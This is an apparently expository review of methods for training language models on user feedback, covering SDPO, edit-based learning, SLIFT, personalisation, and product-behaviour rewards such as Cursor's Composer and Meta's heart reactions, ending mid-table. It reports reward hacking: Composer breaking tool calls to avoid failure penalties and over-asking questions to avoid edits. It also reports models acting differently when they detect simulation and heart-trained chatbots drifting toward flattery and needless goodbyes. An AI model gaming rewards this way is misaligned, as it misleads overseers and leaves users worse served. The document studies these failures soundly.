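Chen and colleagues' retrospective learning (2024) applies the same kind of hindsight to a system's own past conversations, using a later message from the user to help judge the answer before it. Judging the whole answer is imprecise, though, because a complaint often concerns only a few words of it.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* introduces a method that assigns a separate signal to each word, called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It relies on the fact that a language model can often correct its answer once it has read the complaint. Distillation means training one model to reproduce another's probabilities. Here both are the same model, with and without the user's reply in view:

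1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. Software gives the model the original request again, followed by the reply, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It computes how probable each word of its old answer would have been with the reply in view.
4. Training makes words that became more probable more likely in future, and words that became less probable less likely.

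If the $i$-th word of the answer had probability $p_i$ without the reply and has probability $q_i$ with the reply in view, the signal for that word is

$$A_i=\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

Both probabilities take the earlier words of the answer as given. (Strictly, the model works with tokens, which may be parts of words or punctuation marks.)

The user who wrote "I said YES or NO only" had asked whether water is wet and received the answer "YES, water is wet." With invented probabilities, the signals might look like this:

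| Word in the answer | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| water | 0.20 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

Training reinforces "YES" and strongly discourages continuing with "water". The last word, "wet", gets almost no signal, even though the user didn't want it either, because it is the obvious way to finish the sentence once it has started. A label that marked the whole answer as bad would have penalised the correct "YES" too.

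More formally, training brings the model's probabilities without the reply closer to its probabilities with it, by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SDPO}}=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_i\,\big\|\,\bar Q_i\big),$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ contain the probabilities of every possible $i$-th word without and with the reply, and the bar means that $Q_i$ stays fixed during each update. Using the signals $A_i$ to weight the words gives the same update on average, provided that the current model wrote the answer.

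SDPO doesn't need a separate step to decide whether a reply contains feedback. In one example, a user asked for a friendly email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the signals for the email were close to zero. When another user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative signals. But changes of topic sometimes produced weakly positive signals, so a user who gives up on a bad answer and changes the subject could slightly reinforce that answer.

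### Results of self-distillation

The main experiments used about 50,000 interactions from the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user replied at least once. One run instead used a random sample of WildChat of the same size. The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning. The hard prompts come from Arena-Hard and are mostly mathematics and coding.

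| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

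Apart from Qwen3-4B's jump on AlpacaEval, these changes are small. They don't come from imitating the answers in the logs, since training Qwen3-4B to copy those answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. It is less clear how much the content of users' replies contributed. A run that paired each answer with another user's reply would help separate the effect of that content from the effect of the extra instruction.

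SDPO did less well in an outside test. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* applied it to two models on MemoryBench, which tests learning from simulated feedback. Qwen3-8B's average score rose only from 49.2 to 49.6, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.8 to 48.7.

### What the word-by-word signal rewards

SDPO's developers give a theoretical reason why the signal should track what users want. It rests on two assumptions, which they call clearly idealised. The first is a version of noisy rationality. After the answer $y$ in conversation $x$, the user chooses a reply $o$ according to the reward $r(x,y,o)$ of the conversation that it leads to:

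$$P(o\mid x,y)\propto P(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}.$$

The second is that the model takes account of the reply exactly as Bayes' rule requires, which multiplies the probability of the answer by $P(o\mid x,y)/P(o\mid x)$. The signal for the whole answer, $A$, is the logarithm of this factor. Averaged over the replies that the user might give, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_o[A]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the average reward of the answer and $Z(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P(o\mid x)}\big[e^{r(x,y,o)}\big]$.

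Language models don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but even if they did, the signal wouldn't be just the reward plus a constant, because the last term depends on the answer. Suppose one answer is worth 10 to the user whatever they say next, and another is worth 0. The signal is $10-10=0$ for the first and $0-0=0$ for the second, so training doesn't favor the better answer. Under these assumptions, the signal measures how much an answer changes what the user says next. The derivation therefore doesn't guarantee that SDPO makes users more satisfied.

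The experiments on real chats are also biased because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the answers in WildChat, which makes the data off-policy for Qwen and Olmo. Correcting for this would require the probabilities that the GPT models gave to their own words, which the logs don't contain, and SDPO's developers train on the answers without this correction. Training therefore adjusts Qwen's probabilities partway through sentences that Qwen might never have started, and it doesn't fix mistakes that only Qwen makes. A company could avoid most of this bias by training a model on replies to that model's own latest answers.

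### Learning from edits

Unlike a complaint, a user's edit to a model's draft includes the wording the user wanted. One way to use edits is to infer the user's preferences from the difference between the draft and the final text, as Gao and colleagues did in 2024 with PRELUDE and CIPHER. According to *UPSHIFT*, PRELUDE and CIPHER produce a description of these preferences in ordinary language and add it to later prompts. If someone keeps deleting the greeting from drafted emails, for instance, the description might be "prefers emails without a greeting". The model's weights stay the same, and the user could read the description and correct it.

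Coactive learning, a framework that Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed in 2012, assumes only that the edited version is better than the draft. It needn't be the best possible version. If $\phi(x,y)$ lists measurable features of a text and $w$ holds the weight that the learner gives to each, an edit from $y$ to $\bar y$ changes the weights by

$$w\leftarrow w+\phi(x,\bar y)-\phi(x,y).$$

Suppose a user cuts a draft from 200 words to 150 and leaves its five technical terms alone. The weight for length falls, but the weight for technical terms doesn't change, because the learner updates only on what the user changed.

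Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, take the final text as the correct answer. Their system learns from programmers who use CodeBuddy, a coding assistant, at Tencent Cloud:

1. When the assistant offers a completion, software records the code before and after the cursor.
2. While both pieces remain in place and the cursor stays between them, the programmer is still working on the gap.
3. Once the programmer leaves the file or changes the surrounding code, the software takes whatever now fills the gap as the final version.
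4. A larger language model shortens it to the piece that would have been useful as a suggestion at the time. Another check removes faulty code and passwords.
5. The assistant trains to predict that piece from the code around it.

Like behaviour cloning, Echo doesn't learn from the draft the person rejected. It learns when to offer nothing, because about one training example in eleven is empty. The service had more than 10,000 daily users averaging 273 requests each, so the main training set of 50,000 examples is less than 2% of one day's requests.

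Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of all new code that came from the assistant rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. Among users outside the company, acceptance was 37.55% with the Echo model and 25.01% with the earlier one.

Dong and colleagues kept changing how they selected and filtered the data during the five months, so the figures don't isolate the effect of learning from edits. Acceptance can also rise because suggestions become shorter or appear only in easy places. The share of code from the assistant also rose, which suggests that such changes don't fully explain the higher acceptance, although the share rose much less than acceptance did.

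The final code isn't always good, either. Dong and colleagues mention quick hacks and workarounds, which a programmer may leave in place to meet a deadline. A faulty suggestion that the programmer accepts and doesn't fix can also become a training example unless the checks catch it.

### Giving different feedback different updates

One reply can call for several changes that shouldn't all become habits. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* proposes a method called SLIFT, which first splits each reply into separate points. It then compares each point $c$ with the original request $x$. If $V(x)$ is the set of fully valid answers and $V(x;c)$ is the set of those that also satisfy the point, a language model assigns one of three labels:

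- **Fix**, if $V(x;c)=V(x)$. Every valid answer had to satisfy the point anyway.
- **Spec**, if $V(x;c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty. The point narrows the choice among valid answers.
- **Null**, if the point gives no reliable direction, for example because it is vague or makes a separate request.

Suppose someone asks for a vegetarian lasagne, gets a recipe with beef, and replies, "Leave out the beef, use cups instead of grams, and which wine goes with it?" The request to remove the beef is a Fix, the request for cups is a Spec, and the wine question is a Null. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then objects that it should be vegan, the objection is also a Spec, because the original request allowed non-vegan recipes. When Qwen3-8B sorted feedback from real chats, it labeled 19% of the points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Nulls.

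SLIFT trains two small sets of added weights, or adapters, on the same frozen model. The Generalist learns the Fixes by self-distillation. For each word, it minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G\|p^H)+\lambda_B\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^G\|p^B),$$

where $p^G$ contains the Generalist's probabilities, $p^H$ those of the original model with the Fixes in view, and $p^B$ those of the original model without them. The second term, with its weight $\lambda_B$, limits changes that the Fixes don't call for.

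The other adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or outputs the changes to make, which the Generalist applies in a single revision. This adds computation to every request, though on most tests the Specialist changed fewer than 15% of answers.

SLIFT raised the average MemoryBench score from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral3-14B. Ministral scored 51.1 when it learned Fixes and Specs through one shared adapter. Removing the examples that taught the Specialist when to leave an answer alone had a larger effect. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 69.7 to 57.6, about eight points below the untrained model's score.

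After training on 15,000 examples of real feedback, Ministral gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but only about 1 point on new requests from the same source as the training data. The simulated feedback in MemoryBench is much easier to learn from. A language model judged the feedback to be relevant, specific, supported and possible to act on in 97% of MemoryBench's tasks, compared with 50% of the tasks from real chats. Results with simulated users, including those for personalisation below, may therefore overstate how well a method would work with real users.

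### Changing the shared model or adapting to one user

SLIFT's Specialist has no information about which user is asking, so it can learn that some recipes should use cups, but not that a particular user is vegan. A developer therefore also has to decide whether feedback should change the shared model or only one user's answers.

Users differ in how much detail they want. In Jin and colleagues' analysis of 5,000 WildChat users, 50% preferred full, informative answers and 36% preferred concise ones. An update that made every answer longer would suit the first group but make answers worse for the second.

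On the other hand, a shared model benefits from training on data from many different users. Jin and colleagues got better results by training on conversations from 1,268 users than on a similar amount of data from ten. Peng, Qi and colleagues found that reward models improved when the same number of examples came from ten times as many people. New users also benefit from a shared update immediately, while a personal update requires some history from that user.

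*UPSHIFT* adapts a model to a user without changing its weights. It adds the user's average activation change to the model's activations, multiplied by a number that sets its strength. Setting that number to 0 restores the original model, so a developer can undo a mistaken adaptation at once. In a test where the user stated a preference before a long, unrelated conversation, the method raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed the preference from 68.8% to 76.4%.

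SDPO can instead train a copy of the model for one person. A simulated user who liked concise, casual and simple summaries preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge from the same written profile, and was told to comment only on that profile. Real people also complain about facts and change the subject, so they would probably need more than 50 interactions to teach the same preferences.

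Jin and colleagues combine the two approaches. They train one model for all users to make use of a persona, then put each user's persona in the prompt. With guided rewrites, adding the persona raised the win rate for matching the user's preferences from 54.6% to 62.5%. The win rate for following the request fell from 45.5% to 44.5%, so tailoring responses to a user's general tastes may make them slightly worse at following the current request.

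Lessons can also apply to a kind of task instead of a person. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, turn feedback from all users into short rules, such as "use accessible, non-technical news style", and group similar requests that have similar rules. For each group, they ask the model to predict the rules without seeing the feedback. If its predictions are close to the actual rules, they train an adapter to answer such requests directly, and keep it only if a language model judges its answers better than the original model's.

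If the predictions are far off, the feedback may contain information the model lacks, or it may be noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. In that case, Wang and colleagues train an adapter that only criticises draft answers. The original model still writes the final version, so an error learned from the feedback does less damage than if it changed the answers directly.

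## Using product behaviour as a reward

Software has to interpret a user's message before a model can train on it. Many other user actions need less interpretation because the product records them as events. A company can give each event a score, such as +1 when a programmer keeps an edit and −1 when they undo it, and train the model to raise its average score.

| Behaviour | What counts as success | When the company knows |
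|---|---|---|
| Accepting a suggestion | The user presses the accept key | Within seconds |
| Keeping an edit | The code is still there later | After an interval that the company chooses |
| Following up | The next message isn't a complaint | When the user replies, often within an hour |
| Reacting with an emoji | The user adds a heart | Soon after the answer, if at all |
| Returning | The user is active again | Days or weeks later |

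Later outcomes are usually better evidence that the product helped, but they are harder to trace to a particular answer. A user who comes back after a week may have received forty answers before leaving.

### Pressing Tab

Code completion is the simplest case. The assistant suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains its completion model on these choices. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and it doesn't have to make a suggestion each time.

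In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, an ignored one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. In choosing the two numbers, the company judged that one accepted suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones.

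This simple reward ignores how useful the code is. A closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time gets an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time gets only 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion, which presumably reduces the bias towards trivial suggestions.

The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. The gain was mostly that the model interrupted users less, which is still worthwhile, but readers could easily mistake the higher acceptance rate for a 28% increase in usefulness.

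Ignoring a suggestion is also a crude sign of failure. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), an open reproduction of Cursor's method, counts a suggestion as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. This includes users who read slowly or type out the suggested code by hand. The RLinf team didn't have enough users to test this, so a language model scored the completions instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which shows that the training works but not that programmers would accept more suggestions.

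### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code in response to a written request. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how the company trains it on users' behaviour:

1. Cursor serves the current version to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
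2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and collection starts again.

A round takes about five hours, so users may use several versions in a day. The tests include CursorBench, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as a set of tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks. Because the scores don't depend on users' reactions, they can reveal a version that pleases users but solves fewer problems.

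Cursor hasn't published the formula for the rewards. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply and judges whether they were satisfied. Heule and Katz treat moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success and pasting an error report as a reliable sign of failure. Moving on is probably better evidence here than in casual chat, because a programmer usually needs the code to work before building on it, but users also move on when they give up on a feature.

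Real use can't train such a model from scratch. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model must already be good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give it feedback. Composer first practises in simulated coding sessions. Cassano adds that the model can sometimes detect that a session is simulated and behaves differently when it does, which is a good reason to train on real sessions as well.

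### Why the data must be fresh and plentiful

Jain gives the rule behind the updates to the completion model, known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change them. Each action $a$ becomes more probable if its reward $R$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. The average is over actions chosen by the policy $\pi_\theta$ currently in training, but after one update, the recorded actions come from an earlier version. Getting new records requires releasing the new version, which takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours for code completion.

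Reusing old records in training can push a behaviour too far. In an invented example, users would welcome an automatic test with 30% of code changes, but the current version adds one to only 10%, and those tests earn high rewards. If training kept reusing those records, the share of changes with tests would rise well past 30%, because deletions by annoyed users would appear only in the newer version's data. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

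The large batches are necessary because a real user makes each request once. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. With real users, a difference in reward between two sessions may be due to the task or the person's mood. Averaging over many sessions reduces this noise, but the random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of sessions, so halving it takes four times as many. Cassano calls the process "pretty inefficient", partly because the processors sit idle while the next batch arrives.

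### What Cursor measured

To test the result, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare what they do. The tests of Composer 1.5 showed these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that remain in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-ups | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the figures are Cursor's own and come without error bars, sample sizes or underlying rates. How much this matters depends on the size of the test. If 10% of sessions originally led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the rate to about 9.7%, and each version would need around 140,000 independent sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Cursor may well have had that many, but readers can't check.

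Faster answers may also account for some of the other two improvements, since people who wait less may complain less about the same code. If the training reward included kept edits and follow-ups, as seems likely, the first two measures mainly show that the training worked as designed. An independent check would have to measure something else, such as the number of bugs in the code a month later.

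### Two reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues report two ways Composer learned to raise its reward without helping users. Both exploited a gap in how the system scored its work.

The first involved tool calls, which are the instructions Composer gives to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing.

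If success earned a reward of +1 and failure −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would earn $0.2-0.8=-0.6$ on average. A broken call was discarded, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so breaking the call was better than trying whenever the chance of success was below 50%. The discarded examples couldn't reinforce anything directly, but each penalty for a valid attempt made that attempt less probable and everything else, including the unpenalized broken calls, more probable by comparison. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also receives −1, trying is better even when success is unlikely.

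In the second hack, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. This hack was harder to recognise because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward function, asking never became a worse choice, however often Composer did it. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

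A measure such as the Keep Rate could have made this hack look like progress. Suppose that 60 of every 100 requests are easy and 40 are risky, and that users keep 95% of the edits for easy requests and half of those for risky ones. If Composer makes one edit per request, users keep 77 of the 100 edits. If it answers all the risky requests with questions instead, the rate rises to 95%, but users keep only 57 edits.

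### Whether real users make hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training increases the risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any weakness in the chain from data collection to reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to sustain, because real users who are trying to get work done will object, whereas in a simulation a model that cheats gets a higher score. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack shows developers a flaw to fix.

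The argument is right about failures that users notice quickly and react to in a way that the reward includes. For example, a programmer whose code doesn't run will complain or remove it. But the condition about the reward matters most, and neither of Cursor's hacks met it. Users who received needless questions may have been irritated, but their irritation didn't stop the training from producing more of these questions. Cursor's engineers put a stop to this after looking at a separate measure, the editing rate.

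Real users are also poor judges of problems that appear late or that they can't see. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months, and the edit that contains it counts as a success in the meantime. In Kongsilp's experiments, simulated users thanked an agent for tasks it had failed, which is an extreme version of the same problem.

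Developers can also catch reward hacking in simulation, without relying on user complaints. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. The model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another case, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor discovered both cases through automated monitoring. In both simulation and deployment, someone has to look for behaviour that the reward doesn't measure.

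### Training on Love reactions

Meta tested a reward based on Love reactions, the hearts that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply by holding a finger on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these reactions as implicit feedback, although a heart is closer to a thumbs-up than to a kept edit. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one.

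Han and colleagues first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. To test it, they scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users. This didn't rule out reward hacking, because it is harder for a reward model to stay accurate when a chatbot is trained to raise its predictions than to predict hearts for ordinary models.

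They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
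| Change in the helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Repeated, unnecessary goodbyes | No | No | Yes |

The 95% confidence intervals for the increases in hearts are about 0.7% to 18.7% and 18.7% to 37.4%. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, though one person may have sent many. Hearts were rare to begin with, so the larger increase amounts to 280 extra per million prompts.

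In their summary, Han and colleagues claim an increase of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the version with that increase lost 16% of its helpfulness score. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. The reward model tended to give justified refusals low scores, since users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering these examples out barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. They also kept reactions from users acting in bad faith in the data.

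The goodbyes arose because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Rewarding hearts therefore tends to close the conversation, whatever the user needs. When Pang and colleagues instead rewarded a chatbot for getting any reply at all, it asked for information more often, which keeps the conversation going even if the user doesn't need it to continue.

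The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. The largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may value warmth for its own sake. Warmth can also turn into flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Han and colleagues suggest, but had not tested, rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already has a high helpfulness score, so that a warm tone can't make up for a worse answer.

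### Usage and benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to come back. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For someone with a 50% chance of returning, that would mean a 51.9% chance. But people who like the product may both send hearts and return, so getting users to send more hearts may not make them more likely to return. The researchers don't report whether the versions trained on hearts brought more users back.

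Even a return visit doesn't prove that the user benefited. A programmer may come back because yesterday's fix broke something else. Engagement also didn't match stated preference in Pang and colleagues' experiment, where crowdworkers didn't prefer the replies chosen for being likely to get an answer. The crowdworkers weren't the users in those conversations, so this is only indirect evidence of what the users would have preferred.

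Usage can also change when the model doesn't. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, reports that users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions when the editor stopped showing them suggestions they had already ignored, even though the model was the same. A team that looked only at dismissals might have mistaken this for a large improvement in the model.

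Unlike Cursor, Microsoft doesn't use such measures as a training reward. It trains its unified model on a pass-or-fail grade from a language model and uses users' behaviour to compare versions in A/B tests. In one test, dismissals fell by 10.06% with a new model and interface, but the change wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The amount of suggested code that users accepted and kept also fell slightly, and this change wasn't statistically significant either. Comparing several measures helps to show whether users are less annoyed because the suggestions are better or because there is less to dismiss. The model is also less likely to learn to game any of these measures, since it doesn't train directly on them.

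Developers can also ask some users directly how satisfied they are. PULSE, a method from *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025), combines satisfaction ratings with a model's predictions of the missing ratings. On data from over 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, its confidence intervals were 40% narrower than those from a standard A/B test. Ratings are a better measure than clicks of what people say they want, although a satisfied user can still have faulty code.

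### When an agent works for hours

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning only every few hours or less often. They think the feedback will be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

The five-hour cycle is harder to maintain when feedback is rarer. Suppose 20,000 agents are always at work and each update needs 600,000 finished tasks. The batch would be ready in five hours if each task took ten minutes, but would take more than six days if each took five hours. Cursor would then have to update less often, use smaller and noisier batches, or accept data from older versions of the model. More users would help, but a cycle that waits for complete on-policy results can't be shorter than the tasks themselves. Cassano says Cursor was shortening the interval between updates at the time to make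 training more stable, but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

A clear final verdict also gives little information about which step caused it. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and the user rejects the result, most of the calls may have been fine. Working out which actions deserve reward or blame is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as tasks get longer.

Cursor announced Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026 (The Indian Express, *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks*, 2026). Its training uses a more local signal. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the training system inserts a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then trains the model by self-distillation, much as SDPO does for chatbots, but with the developer's hint in place of the user's reply. The announcement doesn't mention real-time training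 on users' behaviour, so it's unclear how much Cursor still uses that signal.

Cursor has since become part of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which released Grok 4.5 in July, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor says the model's training data included trillions of tokens capturing real interactions between developers and agents. A model can learn from such records without a reward for each user's reaction. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer run of reinforcement learning for that later model, weighted towards problems that take many hours, but doesn't explain where the rewards came from.

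## Noisy feedback and repeated updates

Each update to a deployed model uses feedback that is partly wrong, and people then react to the updated model's behaviour, so an error in one round of feedback can affect later rounds. The harm depends largely on whether the error is random or depends on the situation.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that 70% of users are happy with answer A and 50% with answer B, and that software misclassifies 20% of reactions at random. It then records 62% approval for A and 50% for B. A still has the higher approval rate, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so a developer needs about three times as many reactions to detect it.

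More data doesn't fix errors that depend on the situation. If a supervisor always presses the stop button a second late and the robot makes ten decisions a second, the penalty always lands ten decisions after the mistake. A thousand more stops only reinforce the wrong lesson. Other errors have the same character:

- Tired supervisors miss more mistakes. If their shifts end after dark, the log makes night driving look safer than it is.
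- Polite users thank an assistant for failed work, especially when they can't see that it failed.
- Some users leave without a word. If the unhappy ones do so more often, the remaining reactions look too favourable.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what errors do to a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to the same request, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more probable. The outcome depends on Youden's index, $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$. TPR is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, then

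$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the marks. Everything except $J$ is positive, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above 0 and take over if it is below 0. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the marks of a small model learning to write Python, its accuracy rose or fell as this predicts. Errors still cost time. With a checker that never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$, but with one that sometimes does, it shrinks only like $1/t$.

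A favourable average can hide errors concentrated in certain tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that let some faulty code pass. Accuracy on new tasks stayed within the margin the researchers had set in advance, but close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify beforehand.

False rejections can delay learning or stop it. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes a checker that rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved, but later than usual. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model has nothing to learn from and stops improving in that subject. False approvals tend to be worse. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which studies models that reward themselves, correcting some of the false approvals helped more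 than correcting all of the false rejections. Errors that depended on the model's own behaviour also did much more harm than the same amount of independent error.

### Why harder tasks give worse lessons

Many systems copy the attempts that users seem to approve of. Let a reader be software that judges from a user's reaction whether an attempt succeeded, and call each accepted attempt a lesson. If the system succeeds with probability $s$, and the reader accepts a share $a$ of successes and a share $f$ of failures, then the share of failures among the lessons is

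$$\frac{(1-s)f}{sa+(1-s)f}.$$

The invented reader in this table always accepts 70% of successes and 10% of failures. Only the difficulty of the tasks changes:

| System's success rate | Lessons per 100 attempts | Failures among the lessons | Reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46 | 9% | 78% |
| 30% | 28 | 25% | 84% |
| 10% | 16 | 56% | 88% |
| 2% | 11 | 88% | 90% |

Harder tasks produce more failures that a reader can mistake for successes, and fewer real successes to outweigh those mistakes. The reader's accuracy still rises, because it correctly rejects most failures and most attempts at hard tasks fail. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a reader is safe to learn from. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, reports that judges with at most 81% accuracy made a model worse than it was before training, while judges with at least 92%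 accuracy improved it. Those thresholds may not apply to tasks of a different difficulty.

Lessons can help even when 56% of them are failures. The system currently succeeds only 10% of the time, so a model that copied the lessons in proportion would improve to 44%. If lessons are plentiful and always include 70% of successes and 10% of failures, each round would multiply the odds of success by $0.7/0.1=7$. But with 30 attempts a day and a 10% success rate, the system would get about two good lessons and three bad ones on an average day, and no good ones on about one day in nine.

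### What happened over 127 simulated runs

In a preprint dated November 2026, Kongsilp tested how such lessons accumulate in 127 simulated runs lasting up to a year. The learners were two small versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Most runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the smaller model had to find and buy what a user requested. A test on 50 other requests scored its purchases from 0 to 100.

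The runs differed mainly in who or what chose the lessons. Plain users responded to each outcome with a fixed kind of sentence or stayed silent. Realistic users could also be vague, complain politely, or give up with warm thanks.

| What chose the lessons | Simulated users | Average score on day 14 | Course of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | Both kinds | 62–63 | Rose within a week and held |
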